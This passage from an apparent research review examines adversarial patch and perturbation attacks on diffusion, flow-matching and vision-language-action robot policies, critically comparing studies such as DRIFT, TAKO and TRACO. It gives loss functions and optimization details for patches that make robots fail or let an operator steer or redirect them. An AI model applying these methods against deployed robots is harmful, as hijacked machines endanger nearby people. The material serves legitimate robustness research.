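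This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The denoising network receives the image only through the encoder, so any successful attack on the image has to change the features somehow. The comparison with random noise is more informative because it shows that the encoder greatly magnifies certain small changes. Finding out whether the denoising network is also at fault would take a different test, such as shifting the features by the same distance in a random direction. If the actions stayed correct, the attack would depend on how the denoising network responds to shifts in particular directions, as well as on the encoder. The measurements cover only whole-image perturbations, and two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

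Swapping patches between the two policies for the can task gives some indirect support. The transformer policy succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts with a patch optimized on the convolutional policy, about the same as the 22 with its own patch. The convolutional policy succeeded in 27 attempts with the transformer's patch and 8 with its own. A weakness confined to one denoising network should not transfer this well. But both policies learned from the same demonstrations of the same task, which makes this an easy transfer attack.

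The paper states two limits: all the experiments were in simulation, and the team developed no defence. The abstract refers to "adversarial physical patches", but the team only rendered these patches and never printed one for a real camera. Lee and colleagues later argued that random affine transforms cannot prepare a flat patch for the viewpoint changes a wrist camera produces.

### Universal perturbations against five policies

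Chen and colleagues attacked only diffusion policies, so their results could not show whether denoising makes a policy easier or harder to attack than other designs. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Attacks On Modern Behavior Cloning Policies*, compared a diffusion policy with four other behaviour-cloning methods:

- Vanilla behaviour cloning outputs one action directly and learns by minimizing the squared error.
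- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images and outputs a mixture of several likely actions.
- VQ-BET picks from a learned vocabulary of action chunks and then refines the choice.
- Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) learns a score for every combination of image and action. To act, it samples many candidate actions and narrows them down to the best-scoring one.

The first three are "explicit" methods, which produce an action in one pass. IBC and diffusion policies are "implicit" because they reach an action by refining it repeatedly.

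A universal perturbation is a single pattern added to every image. The team optimized one for each policy by raising that policy's training loss. They limited the perturbation to 6.25% of the brightness range, about twice the limit Chen and colleagues used. They attacked both the front and wrist cameras but did not alter the gripper's position readings. Results are averages over three random seeds with 50 starting positions each. Each cell gives the success rate without an attack, then the rate with one, except for Push-T, where the numbers are average scores.

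| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 94% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 20% → 0% | 65% → 10% |
| LSTM-GMM | 98% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 82% → 0% | 69% → 9% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 0% | 96% → 0% | 59% → 0% | 62% → 8% |
| IBC | 77% → 71% | 7% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 72% → 57% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 99% → 0% | 89% → 25% |

The 10% for LSTM-GMM on the can task is probably a misprint, since the paper elsewhere gives 100% for the same method without an attack.

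Kalra and colleagues conclude that implicit policies are more robust than explicit ones, though still vulnerable. For the diffusion policy, only one of the four tasks supports this conclusion. It kept 28% of its score on Push-T, where the explicit methods kept 13–15%, but like them it failed completely on the three arm tasks. The result on Lift also contradicts the earlier study, which had made the policy seem immune. Both teams attacked a convolutional diffusion policy that Chi and colleagues had released for this task. A fixed perturbation of 3% had no effect in the earlier study, while one of 6.25% made the policy fail every time in the later one. The larger perturbation is the obvious explanation, although the two teams also used different optimization methods.

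IBC looks much more robust on Lift and Push-T, though there is reason to doubt the Push-T result. It could barely do the other two tasks even without an attack. On Push-T, a perturbation optimized on IBC left it with a score of 57%, but perturbations optimized on the other four policies left it with 24–47%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The most likely explanation is that the white-box optimization worked badly, perhaps because IBC's training loss is a poor guide to how it picks actions. The paper's transfer results also give 14% for IBC under its own perturbation on Push-T, which contradicts the 57% in the main results. The Lift numbers are more consistent, and no perturbation reduced IBC below 64% on that task.

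The team suggests that randomness in choosing actions helps the implicit methods resist the attack. IBC compares many candidates, so a fixed perturbation may not spoil them all. In a diffusion policy, the same perturbation enters every denoising step and shifts the result in a consistent direction. This agrees with the evidence from DP-Attacker that the damage happens in the features, before denoising begins.

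The diffusion policy did better against perturbations built on other networks. It succeeded in every attempt on Lift under all four, and in 94–98% of attempts on Square. On the can task, its success rate fell to 42% with the perturbations from vanilla behaviour cloning and VQ-BET. Perturbations built on the diffusion policy were also quite effective against other networks, and on Square they reduced the success rates of both vanilla behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM to zero.

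Random noise, without any optimization, accounts for part of that second result. LSTM-GMM succeeded in 82% of its Square attempts without a perturbation and 36% with a random one, and that drop is more than half of its loss. The diffusion policy still succeeded in 98% of attempts with random noise.

Kalra and colleagues also tested perturbations made for policies with a ResNet-18 image encoder on policies with a larger encoder, ResNet-50. The larger diffusion policy still succeeded in every Lift trial, but its success rate on the can task fell from 88% to 30%. VQ-BET's success rate on the can task stayed at 70%. A different encoder therefore protected some policies completely and others only a little, so an attacker without the exact network cannot count on success.

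On the arm tasks, the diffusion policy outputs absolute gripper positions, while the other methods output movements relative to the current position. If a perturbation shifts every command by 2 mm, a policy with absolute positions ends up about 2 mm off, while a policy with relative movements drifts by another 2 mm at each step unless it corrects itself. Some of the diffusion policy's resistance to transferred perturbations may therefore come from its action format and not from denoising. Training the other methods on absolute positions would separate the two explanations.

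## A gripper patch against flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies had a reputation for robustness, much as diffusion policies did after Kalra and colleagues' comparison. The reputation came from a benchmark in *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested three VLAs on LIBERO tasks under 17 kinds of disturbance, such as camera noise, rotated images, extra objects, reworded instructions and errors added to the robot's movements. Averaged over all 17, the flow-matching model π0 succeeded in 62.6% of trials, compared with 34.4% for OpenVLA, which outputs actions one token at a time.

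Flow matching probably explains only a small part of that gap. π0-FAST shares π0's underlying vision-language model but outputs tokens instead of using flow matching, and it came within 5.1 percentage points of π0. But π0 did poorly when Guo and colleagues turned random pixels black or white, with a success rate of 20.8%, slightly below OpenVLA's 21.6%. None of the benchmark's 17 disturbances was an image pattern optimized against the network, so we can't tell from these results how well π0 would perform against an adversarial patch.

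Tae and Lee tested this in *DRIFT* (August 2026). One small patch in the wrist camera's image made π0 fail almost every task it could otherwise do. They call the reported robustness "largely illusory". That is a fair warning against reading too much into the benchmark, but the two results are compatible, because a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail against an optimized pattern.

### Targeting the first velocity

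π0 starts from random noise and reaches a finished action chunk in ten equal steps, as Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe. This is Euler integration:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o), \qquad \tau = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.9$$

Here $A^\tau$ is the unfinished action chunk, *o* is the observation (camera images, instruction and joint positions), and $v_\theta$ is the velocity the network computes. At τ = 0 the chunk is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is finished.

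As in a diffusion policy, every step uses the same image information, so a patch influences all ten velocities. *DRIFT* attacks "only the first step" in the limited sense that the loss used to design the patch measures only the first velocity.

For step *k*, with steps counted from 0, that loss is

$$L_k(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\left\| v_\theta(A_{\text{adv}}^{k/10}, o^{+}) - v_\theta(A_{\text{clean}}^{k/10}, o) \right\|^{2}$$

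where δ is the patch, *o*⁺ is the observation with the patch in it, and *D* is a collection of recorded observations. Projected gradient descent changes the patch's pixels to make this difference as large as possible. Unlike the noise-prediction loss of DP-Attacker, it needs no demonstrated actions, because it compares the policy's output with and without the patch.

At *k* = 0, the loss measures how far the patch moves the actions of a one-step version of the policy. If the policy took one large step instead of ten, its action chunk would be the starting noise plus the first velocity, so patched and clean chunks with the same starting noise would differ by the difference in their first velocities.

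The one-step version can perform as well as the original. In *When One Step Is Enough*, Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5, the successor to π0, with one step and with ten. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 98.9% of trials with one step and 98.5% with ten. On the group with longer tasks, it succeeded in 94.4% with either. They tested neither π0 nor any attack. If π0 behaves similarly, its first velocity already determines most of what the robot will do, which would explain why targeting that velocity is enough.

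To make the patch, Tae and Lee recorded 696 wrist-camera images from 30 normal runs on LIBERO-Spatial, one of the benchmark's four task groups. They started with a grey square and ran 500 rounds of optimization, drawing new images from the collection each time. The result is a single pattern for all tasks. For π0 it measures 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the wrist image.

### A patch that moves with the camera

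A wrist camera and the gripper are attached to the same part of the arm, so the gripper's body stays in one place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. A sticker on it would keep the same size, angle and position throughout a trial, without the changes in distance and viewpoint that weakened the printed patches in Yuan and Zhang's photographs. There should also be little motion blur on the sticker, because it moves with the camera. The sticker also cannot pass out of view, which happened to the disruptive object in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

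To attach the sticker, the attacker has to get close enough to touch the robot. Lighting can still change the sticker's colours, and an object in the gripper may cover it. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) had already proposed sticking patches to a robot's arm or gripper.

Tae and Lee tested their patch only digitally, pasting it over the same square at the bottom centre of the simulated wrist image before the policy received it. They describe the patch as physically realizable and estimate its real width at 2–3 cm. At that scale, mounting a sticker 2 mm off would shift it by two or three pixels. They optimized the patch without shifts, rotations or lighting changes, so its tolerance for these changes is unknown. A real sticker would also follow the slant of the gripper's surface, and it could appear in the scene camera's image, which Tae and Lee left unchanged.

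*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes tests on a physical robot, the two-armed Aloha, using an adversarial object against π0 and another VLA, RDT. In its comparison of camera views, the object reduced success by 16.2–21.3% through the wrist cameras and by 11.8–14.9% through the camera above the robot. This supports the choice of the wrist view, though the effect is far smaller than that of the pasted patch.

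### Near-total failure in simulation

Tae and Lee define attack success as the share of the policy's normal success rate that the patch removes. If a policy completes 95% of trials normally and 19% with the patch, the attack success rate is 80%. Without a patch, π0 completed 95.0% of trials and π0.5 completed 97.3%. The results below are averages over the four LIBERO task groups, with 100 trials per group for each of three random seeds.

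| Patch | Attack success on π0 | Attack success on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA (targets the finished actions) | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA (targets the image features) | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| *DRIFT* | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patches for π0.5 were 64 pixels wide, covering about 8% of the wrist image, because the newer model withstood smaller patches better than π0 did. EDPA also used a 64-pixel patch on π0 because it did not work at 32 pixels.

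The random patch had the same size and position as the optimized one, so nearly all of the damage comes from the optimized pattern. The difference between the two is much clearer than in most of Chen and colleagues' patch tests. On the three task groups that supplied none of the pattern's training images, attack success was still at least 99.6% for π0 and at least 97.3% for π0.5.

Tae and Lee reimplemented two earlier attacks, UADA and EDPA, with the same number of optimization rounds. Their version of UADA compares the finished action chunks and computes gradients back through all ten steps, much like the end-to-end loss that Chen and colleagues found slow and unreliable. Its results on π0.5 varied widely. On one task group, the mean over three seeds was 33.0% with a standard deviation of 47.4 points, as would happen if one patch nearly always worked and the other two never did. A loss on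 finished actions can evidently lead to a strong patch, but the optimization usually fails to find one.

Under attack, the robot usually failed by closing its gripper too early. In five recorded runs, π0 closed it within the first seven control steps. Without the patch, it did so at about step 46, when it had reached the bowl. The attacked arm kept moving, but its closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. On one of these tasks, Tae and Lee also measured the network's attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction to each part of the wrist image. The patch's area received 1.7% of this attention without the patch and 28–33% with it. Brown and colleagues had explained their toaster sticker similarly, as a pattern more conspicuous than any real object.

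The patch needs a minimum amount of contrast. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could depart from its starting value, attack success was at most 8.2% for limits up to 5% of the brightness range, but 97% at a limit of 10%. A greyscale version, which is harder to notice against a dark gripper, needed about twice that limit but reached 100%.

The attack depends heavily on having the target policy's weights. A 64-pixel patch optimized on π0 had 8.9% attack success on π0.5, barely more than the 6.5% for random pixels. A patch of the same size optimized on π0.5 had 24.7% attack success on π0, but Tae and Lee report no random patch of that size on π0 to compare it with. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) later tried to make attacks transfer between policies, using a patch beneath the object to be grasped.

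### How an early error spreads

Tae and Lee attribute the weakness of the first step to a cascade in which an error in the first velocity changes the unfinished actions, which changes the next velocity, and so on. They took this idea from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *FlowHijack* retrained a policy to misbehave when a trigger appeared in view, whereas DRIFT does not change the policy's weights.

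Whether an early error grows depends on the velocity field. Suppose the unfinished action is a single number with an error *e*, and the velocity changes by λ*e* in response. Each step of size 0.1 then gives

$$e_{k+1} = (1 + 0.1\lambda)\,e_k$$

When λ = 1, the field is expanding, so nearby paths move apart and an error from the first step grows to 1.1⁹ = 2.36 times its original size over the remaining nine steps. When λ = −1, the field is contracting, and the error shrinks to 0.9⁹ = 0.39 times its original size.

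This calculation removes the patch after the first step, whereas a real patch stays in the image. If it adds the same error at every step, the totals look quite different:

| Velocity field | Final error, patch present at first step only | Final error, patch present at all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding, λ = 1 | 2.36 | 15.9 |
| Neutral, λ = 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Contracting, λ = −1 | 0.39 | 6.5 |

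The unit of error is the error that the patch adds in one step. Even in the expanding field, the first step contributes only about 15% of the final error. A patch can therefore do great damage without a cascade if a pattern designed for the first velocity also disturbs the later velocities in a similar direction.

Tae and Lee tested the cascade by showing π0 the patch at only one step and clean images at the other nine. When the patch appeared early, the disturbance first shrank and then grew again about threefold. No constant λ produces that pattern, so the real field's behavior must vary between stages. The immediate disturbance was largest when the patch appeared at the third or fourth step, not the first.

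However, the paper's graph shows the difference in velocity, not the error in the actions. In the one-number example, the velocity difference under clean images is λ*e*. If the error halves while λ goes from −1 to −6, the velocity difference triples even though the actions get closer to the correct ones.

Something like this may be happening. *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (Rautela, 2026) analyses how π0.5 responds to small changes in its unfinished actions. In one fully computed case close to the finished actions, small changes were shrinking in 319 of 320 independent directions. A measure of the strongest contraction rose from 0.51 at the noise end to 16.41 near the finished actions. These results come from clean images, a single noise draw and a different model from the injection test. Rautela also notes that the method can miss temporary growth. Measuring the error in π0's finished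 actions after a one-step injection would show whether the cascade amplifies it.

### Why targeting more steps weakened the patch

If early errors matter most, a loss that covers several early steps might be expected to produce a stronger patch. Tae and Lee found the opposite on π0:

| Steps in the loss | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
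| First three | 73.8% | 59.4% | 90.3% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| First five | 72.3% | 67.0% | 95.3% | 84.1% | 79.7% |

These patches all stayed in the image for all ten steps, and only the loss differed. The small gap between three and five steps means little, because results varied widely between seeds. On the Goal tasks, the three-step average had a standard deviation of 27.7 points.

A patch optimized for any one of the first six steps made nearly all tasks fail, while patches for the last four had almost no effect. Of those six, the first takes the least compute to target, because reaching a later one requires running the network through every step before it.

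Tae and Lee attribute the weaker results to gradient conflict. Each step in the loss has its own gradient. The optimizer adds these gradients together, and if they point in different directions, they partly cancel. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. To measure the cancellation over a set of steps *S*, Tae and Lee compare the length of the sum with the sum of the lengths:

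$$R(S) = \frac{\left\|\sum_{k\in S} g_k\right\|}{\sum_{k\in S}\left\|g_k\right\|}$$

*R* is 1 if all the gradients agree and 0 if they cancel completely. It was 0.94 for the first three steps, 0.88 for the first five and 0.45 for all ten.

A 6% loss in gradient length seems too small to explain a 22-point drop in attack success. Length should not matter much anyway, because this optimizer uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If conflict is the cause, the problem must be the direction of the combined gradient.

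A second experiment supports that reading. It used PCGrad, which takes pairs of opposing gradients and removes the part of each that works against the other. Attack success rose from 92% to 100% for three steps and from 77% to 100% for five, so wider losses can yield equally strong patches if the optimizer handles the conflict. For all ten steps, attack success rose only from 14.9% to 30.9%, so conflict between pairs of steps is at best part of the explanation in that case.

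### An attack on the whole path

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* that including every step can help. They attacked π0.5 on LIBERO with faint changes to the whole camera image, recomputed each time the policy planned new actions. This requires access to the camera stream during the task, so a printed object could not carry out this attack.

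Leaving out terms that both versions of the attack share, the loss is

$$J = \sum_{h=1}^{5}\omega_h\left\|a_h^{\text{adv}}-a_h^{\text{clean}}\right\| + w\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|v_k^{\text{adv}}-v_k^{\text{clean}}\right\|$$

The first sum measures how far the attack moves the five actions the robot executes before it plans again. The second measures how far it moves the velocities along the whole path, which had *K* = 5 steps in these tests. For comparison, Pan and colleagues set *w* to zero and kept the number of optimization rounds the same.

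| Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Fall in success rate, actions only | Fall in success rate, actions and path |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 points | 98 points |
| 2 | 87 points | 91 points |
| 1 | 17 points | 38 points |

Random noise at the largest limit caused no failures. The path term made a clear difference to failures only at the smallest limit, where there were just eight seeds with a few trials each. The evidence for its effect on actions is firmer. At that limit, it moved them further from normal in all eight seeds, by 129% on average. On two other tasks, it again moved the actions further in every paired comparison, but at the smallest limit the patch caused at most occasional failures with or without the path term.

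The two studies compare different losses, so their results do not conflict. Pan and colleagues show that adding the velocities along the path to a loss on the actions improves it, but they never tested the first velocity by itself. Tae and Lee show that a loss on the first velocity does better than a loss on several velocities or on the finished actions. Both studies find that the finished actions alone are a weaker target.

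The settings also differ in a way that could affect gradient conflict. A universal patch has to work on hundreds of images with one small set of pixels, while Pan and colleagues optimize every pixel in the image for one moment at a time. If different steps require incompatible changes to a small patch, it may be easier to satisfy them together across a whole image. Running the first-velocity loss in Pan and colleagues' set-up, with the same pixel limits, would show whether including the rest of the path still makes the attack stronger.

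## Steering a diffusion policy by switching patches

Test-time Adversarial Takeover (TAKO), which Yin and colleagues introduced in June 2026, lets an attacker respond to what the robot does during a trial. An attacker using DP-Attacker or *DRIFT* cannot do this, having fixed the patch's pattern before the trial. Yin and colleagues prepared four patches, one each to bias the robot's movement forward, backward, left and right. A person watches the robot and switches between the patches with a keyboard. Each patch appears in the camera image only while the person holds down its key.

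When the person releases the key, the policy receives ordinary images again and resumes its own task on the next action chunk. But the robot is still where the attack left it and may not recover. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) offers a way to measure this lasting effect by removing a patch at a chosen moment and running the policy on clean images from the position the robot has reached.

### One patch for each direction

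To make the "left" patch, the program puts the pattern into recorded camera images, lets the policy generate its actions, and averages the movement along the left–right axis. It then changes the pixels to push that average further left. For a command *c*, the loss is

$$L_c(\delta) = -\sigma_c\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat{a}_{t,d_c}(o,\delta)\right]$$

Here δ is the patch, *o* is an observation drawn from a collection *D*, and *H* is the number of actions in the chunk. $\hat{a}_{t,d_c}$ is the patched policy's action at step *t* along the chosen axis $d_c$, and $\sigma_c$ is +1 or −1 depending on the direction. The loss measures only how strongly the patch pushes the policy's actions in the chosen direction, averaged over many images. It doesn't include a destination or any example of good behaviour.

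The gradients run back through the whole denoising chain, as in the end-to-end loss that Chen and colleagues found slow. Yin and colleagues limited the computation by shortening the chain, usually to ten steps, and optimizing one patch took about ten minutes on a single GPU.

Each patch covers a quarter of the image and can change a pixel by up to 25% of the brightness range. This limit suggests that the program adds the pattern to the underlying pixels rather than replacing them.

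### Why copying a policy with a moved goal fails

A more obvious attack is to move the goal in the image, record the policy's actions, and optimize a patch that produces the same actions when the goal is in its usual place. Yin and colleagues call this target-policy matching. It reached the attacker's target in none of 40 trials on any of their four tasks.

To find the reason, they moved the target area in the block-pushing task Push-T in each of four directions and ran the policy without a patch. It succeeded in 0 of 40 trials, and its actions were nearly the same wherever the goal was. Every demonstration had used the same goal position, so training had never required the policy to learn where the goal was. Optimizing a patch to copy these actions therefore wouldn't teach it to steer the policy left for one goal and right for another.

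Other evidence suggests such goal-locked behaviour is common in policies trained on few demonstrations. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between those places, the policy replayed one of the neighbouring demonstrations almost exactly instead of blending them. It replayed a demonstration even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog.

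Memorization may also help explain why TAKO works. The Push-T demonstrations contain movements in every direction, so a "left" patch might simply make the policy reproduce leftward movements from them. An operator could then reach a new place by combining those movements in a new order. Comparing the actions produced under each patch with the nearest demonstrations would test this, but Yin and colleagues report no such comparison.

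VLAs can also be partly goal-locked, even though they take instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), OpenVLA and π0 still reached for an object's usual location after the experimenters moved the object. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), VLAs kept doing the original task when the instruction named a different object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) argues that such models respond to both words and images but use them to select a memorized movement that may not suit the scene.

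Yin and colleagues give a second reason for the failure. Even good target actions become outdated, because the attacked robot moves to positions the attacker didn't record. They conclude that target matching is fundamentally incompatible with taking over a robot. This conclusion is too broad, because matching works when the policy can already perform the attacker's task.

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked five VLAs that can perform several tasks in the same scene, depending on the instruction. The attacker wants the robot to do a different task from the one the user requested, and gets target actions by giving the same VLA the instruction for that other task. With targets recorded in advance and faint changes to the whole image, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46.9%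 of trials, compared with 0.1% for random noise of the same strength.

Ye and colleagues then developed TRACO, which keeps the targets up to date. It runs the robot under the current perturbation, computes the VLA's action for the attacker's task at each position reached, updates the perturbation, and repeats. Training concentrates on the point where the robot stops making progress but still includes the earlier steps that led there. Success rose to 85.2%.

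Updating stale targets explains only part of that gain. Ye and colleagues separated the two changes on one model, where success rose from 43.6% to 58.4% with fresh targets, and then to 89.2% with the focus on stalled progress. For patches covering 3.5% of the image, the full method raised average success across the five models only from 46.6% to 53.5%. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem of stale targets in attacks that reword the instruction.

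TRACO uses feedback only while the attacker is preparing the perturbation, which then stays fixed. TAKO's patches are also fixed, but the operator provides feedback during the attack.

### Four tasks, one of them manipulation

Yin and colleagues tested TAKO on Push-T, a simulated delivery drone, a simulated robot moving through a house, and a real wheeled robot in a corridor. Only Push-T involves manipulation, and its robot is a disc that moves in two dimensions, so they did not test the attack on a robot arm.

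They first tested the patches on 300 recorded images per task. Directional success is the share of images in which the patch shifts the average predicted movement in the intended direction, compared with the same image without a patch. They trained versions of each policy for three inference methods: DDPM, the original form of diffusion, which takes up to 100 steps; DDIM, a shortcut that takes far fewer; and flow matching.

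| | Push-T | Drone | Simulated house | Real wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional success, DDPM | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Directional success, DDIM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Directional success, flow matching | 99.2% | 100% | 70.3% | 97.3% |
| Target reached, human operator with TAKO | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Target reached, target-policy matching | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

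The paper has no random-patch control, but the directional measure partly makes up for that. Any sideways shift is either left or right, so an unoptimized patch that scored 80% as a "left" patch would score about 20% as a "right" one, and would average about 50% over all four directions. The patches for the simulated house are therefore only moderately better than chance, while those for Push-T and the drone almost always work.

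Four researchers each made ten attempts per task to steer the robot to a marker that only they could see, and every attempt succeeded, even in the simulated house. The person steering can correct a wrong turn by releasing the key or trying another, so a patch that works two times in three can be good enough. With 40 successes in 40 trials for each task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

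In these trials, the real robot ran the flow-matching policy, for which the patches worked in 97.3% of images. The 40 successes therefore don't show that an operator could steer the diffusion versions of the policy, for which the patches were much less reliable. The comparison with target-policy matching also changes both the patches and the presence of an operator at the same time.

### The same patches with and without feedback

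Yin and colleagues separated those two factors in Push-T by changing only how they used their own patches. In the open-loop version, one patch stayed in the image throughout the trial. In the closed-loop version, an operator switched patches while trying to move the disc in a straight line. They ran ten pairs of trials per direction, using the same random starting noise for both trials in a pair, and measured how far the disc strayed sideways over 150 steps.

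Sideways drift grew quickly without feedback but stayed low with an operator, and the difference was statistically significant in all four directions. A patch meant to push right also pushes a little up or down, and these small errors accumulate unless someone corrects them. Feedback usually helps a policy recover from an attack, but here the attacker uses it to correct the policy's unwanted movements.

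Holding one key for 150 steps is about the simplest attack possible without feedback, though. A stronger comparison would be to replay an operator's successful sequence of key presses from a slightly different starting position. The experiment also measured drift, so it does not show how often an attacker without feedback would reach a target.

### Patch size and visibility

Smaller patches still changed the direction of movement, but they didn't always give an operator useful control. The shifts below are in pixels of the Push-T workspace, which is 512 pixels wide.

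| Patch | Share of image | Directional success | Average shift | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.8% | 79% | 37 pixels | Could not steer the disc |
| 32 × 32 | 11% | 94% | 93 pixels | Could steer, but pushing the block to a target was difficult |
| 48 × 48 | 25% | 98% | 146 pixels | Could steer and push the block to a target |

A 2.8% patch is about the same size as the patches that caused failures in DP-Attacker and *DRIFT*. Steering a robot precisely seems to take a much larger pattern than making it fail, at least on this task.

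The size of the shift also depends on how much each pixel is allowed to change. With a limit of 6% of the brightness range, the average shift was only 13 pixels. It rose to 62 pixels at 13% and 146 at 25%, then levelled off, reaching 187 with no effective limit. The patch's position also made a large difference. A 32-pixel "right" patch shifted the movement by 97 pixels when placed at the centre of the image, but by only 6 in the top left corner. The corner patch still had 89% directional success, so this measure can be high even when the patch hardly changes the robot's movement.

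### More denoising steps do not remove the bias

If denoising could clean up the effect of a patch, a longer chain should weaken it. In Push-T, Yin and colleagues varied the number of DDIM steps they used when optimizing the patch:

| Steps used to make the patch | Directional success | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 52 pixels |
| 3 | 97% | 140 pixels |
| 5 | 98% | 144 pixels |
| 10 | 98% | 146 pixels |
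| 20 | 98% | 152 pixels |

This shows only how much of the chain an attacker has to include when making a patch, and three steps work nearly as well as twenty. The comparison of inference methods is more direct evidence about the policy's own chain. The Push-T patches had 98.5% directional success with 100 DDPM steps and 99.0% with a short DDIM chain. On the real robot's policy, the figures were 75.5% and 74.5%.

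Both results fit the view that the damage happens in the image features. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) revised their comparison of cloning methods in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* and again found that a fixed perturbation made the diffusion policy fail completely on the can task. On Lift, however, the policy's success rate under attack is 47% in the revision, up from zero in the earlier version.

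With a single step, *DRIFT* produced a very strong patch against π0, but TAKO produced a weak one. The two attacks differ in both policy and aim, and it is unclear which difference is responsible. Making a robot fail may require less control over its final actions than moving it in a chosen direction.

### What a printed version would have to overcome

TAKO requires the target network's weights and access to its camera stream. In the real-robot experiment, the robot sent its images over a wireless link to a workstation, where software added the patch before the policy received them. There was no physical pattern in the corridor. Yin and colleagues mark the attack as physically realizable in a comparison table, but they name physical patches as future work.

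The first obstacle to using a printed pattern is its size. For the example camera, with a focal length of 200 pixels and an image 224 pixels wide, a quarter of the image is a square of 112 by 112 pixels. At a distance of 80 cm, a print would have to be about 45 cm wide to fill that square. It would also hide whatever was behind it, while the digital pattern leaves the scene partly visible. If the camera moved, the print would have to move with it to stay in the same part of the image.

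Yin and colleagues did not optimize the patches to withstand changes in position, angle or lighting. They used expectation over transformation, but averaged only over the policy's random starting noise, and this averaging made no measurable difference to the result.

The attacker would also have to switch patterns while the robot is moving. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) did this with printed patches in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*. Their attacking drone carried one patch on each side and turned to show the one it needed to a second drone, which was supposed to follow a person. The goal was to make the second drone fly along a curve that moved one metre from side to side. With both the person and the attacker present, the second drone was on average 0.34 m from that path, compared with 0.57 m when it followed the person undisturbed.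 The attacker's control was therefore rather loose, and the person's route happened to help during part of the flight. The patches also caused so much drag that the attacker could not fly fast.

Screens can switch patches faster. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes screens that change their pattern with the camera's viewing angle. *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses a single printed patch whose effect changes with a trigger such as the lighting.

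An attacker who can touch the camera might put a transparent display in front of the lens. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this to attack traffic-sign recognition. The pattern stays in place in the image and the scene remains visible behind it, much as in TAKO. But the display changes the pattern's colours, the camera blurs anything so close to the lens, and the camera's exposure settings alter the pattern further. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict these changes and optimized their patterns through it. Such a display can only add light, so it could not reproduce the parts of a TAKO patch that darken the image.

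Robot arms are a further problem because their policies in robosuite typically output seven numbers per step, for position, rotation and the gripper. Pushing each number in both directions would take 14 patches, and an operator would have to combine them precisely enough to grasp something. Many arms also have a second camera, which might give the policy enough clean information to act correctly unless it had its own patches.

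An attacker who wants only one outcome doesn't need to switch patches. Lee and colleagues' textured object draws a gripper towards itself without an operator. Ye and colleagues put a printed patch on a wall in view of a real SO-101 arm whose VLA had been told to pick up a toy bee. The arm picked up a watch instead, as the attacker wanted, in 8 of 15 trials with the TRACO patch and 4 of 15 with a patch made from fixed targets. A difference that small could be due to chance, and the arm could already pick up the watch when asked.

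## Printed patches against vision-language-action models

The wall patch that Ye and colleagues used on an SO-101 arm came late in a line of work that began in November 2024, when Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues published patch attacks on the VLA OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They presented the work at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025, and later attacks on VLAs routinely use its losses as baselines.

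At each step, OpenVLA receives one image from a fixed scene camera and outputs seven numbers that specify movement along three axes, rotation about three axes, and whether the gripper is open or closed. Because it doesn't use a wrist camera, which would move with the arm, the attacker avoids most of the changes in distance and angle that weaken a printed pattern.

### Three losses for a network that picks actions from a list

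OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a robot action into 256 bins and picks the most likely bin, so it works like a classifier. The usual attack on a classifier pushes the network away from the correct answer. Against OpenVLA, this attack can succeed without doing harm, because a bin is only about 0.007 wide on the model's scale and the next bin means almost the same movement. Taowen Wang and colleagues kept this attack as a baseline, called UMA, and designed three losses of their own.

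UADA (untargeted action discrepancy attack) pushes each number towards whichever end of its range is farther from the demonstrated action. To get a smooth gradient, it uses the average of all bins, weighted by their probabilities:

$$s_i = \sum_{b=1}^{256} p_{i,b}\,\frac{b}{256}, \qquad L_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i\in I}\left(s_i - e_i\right)^2$$

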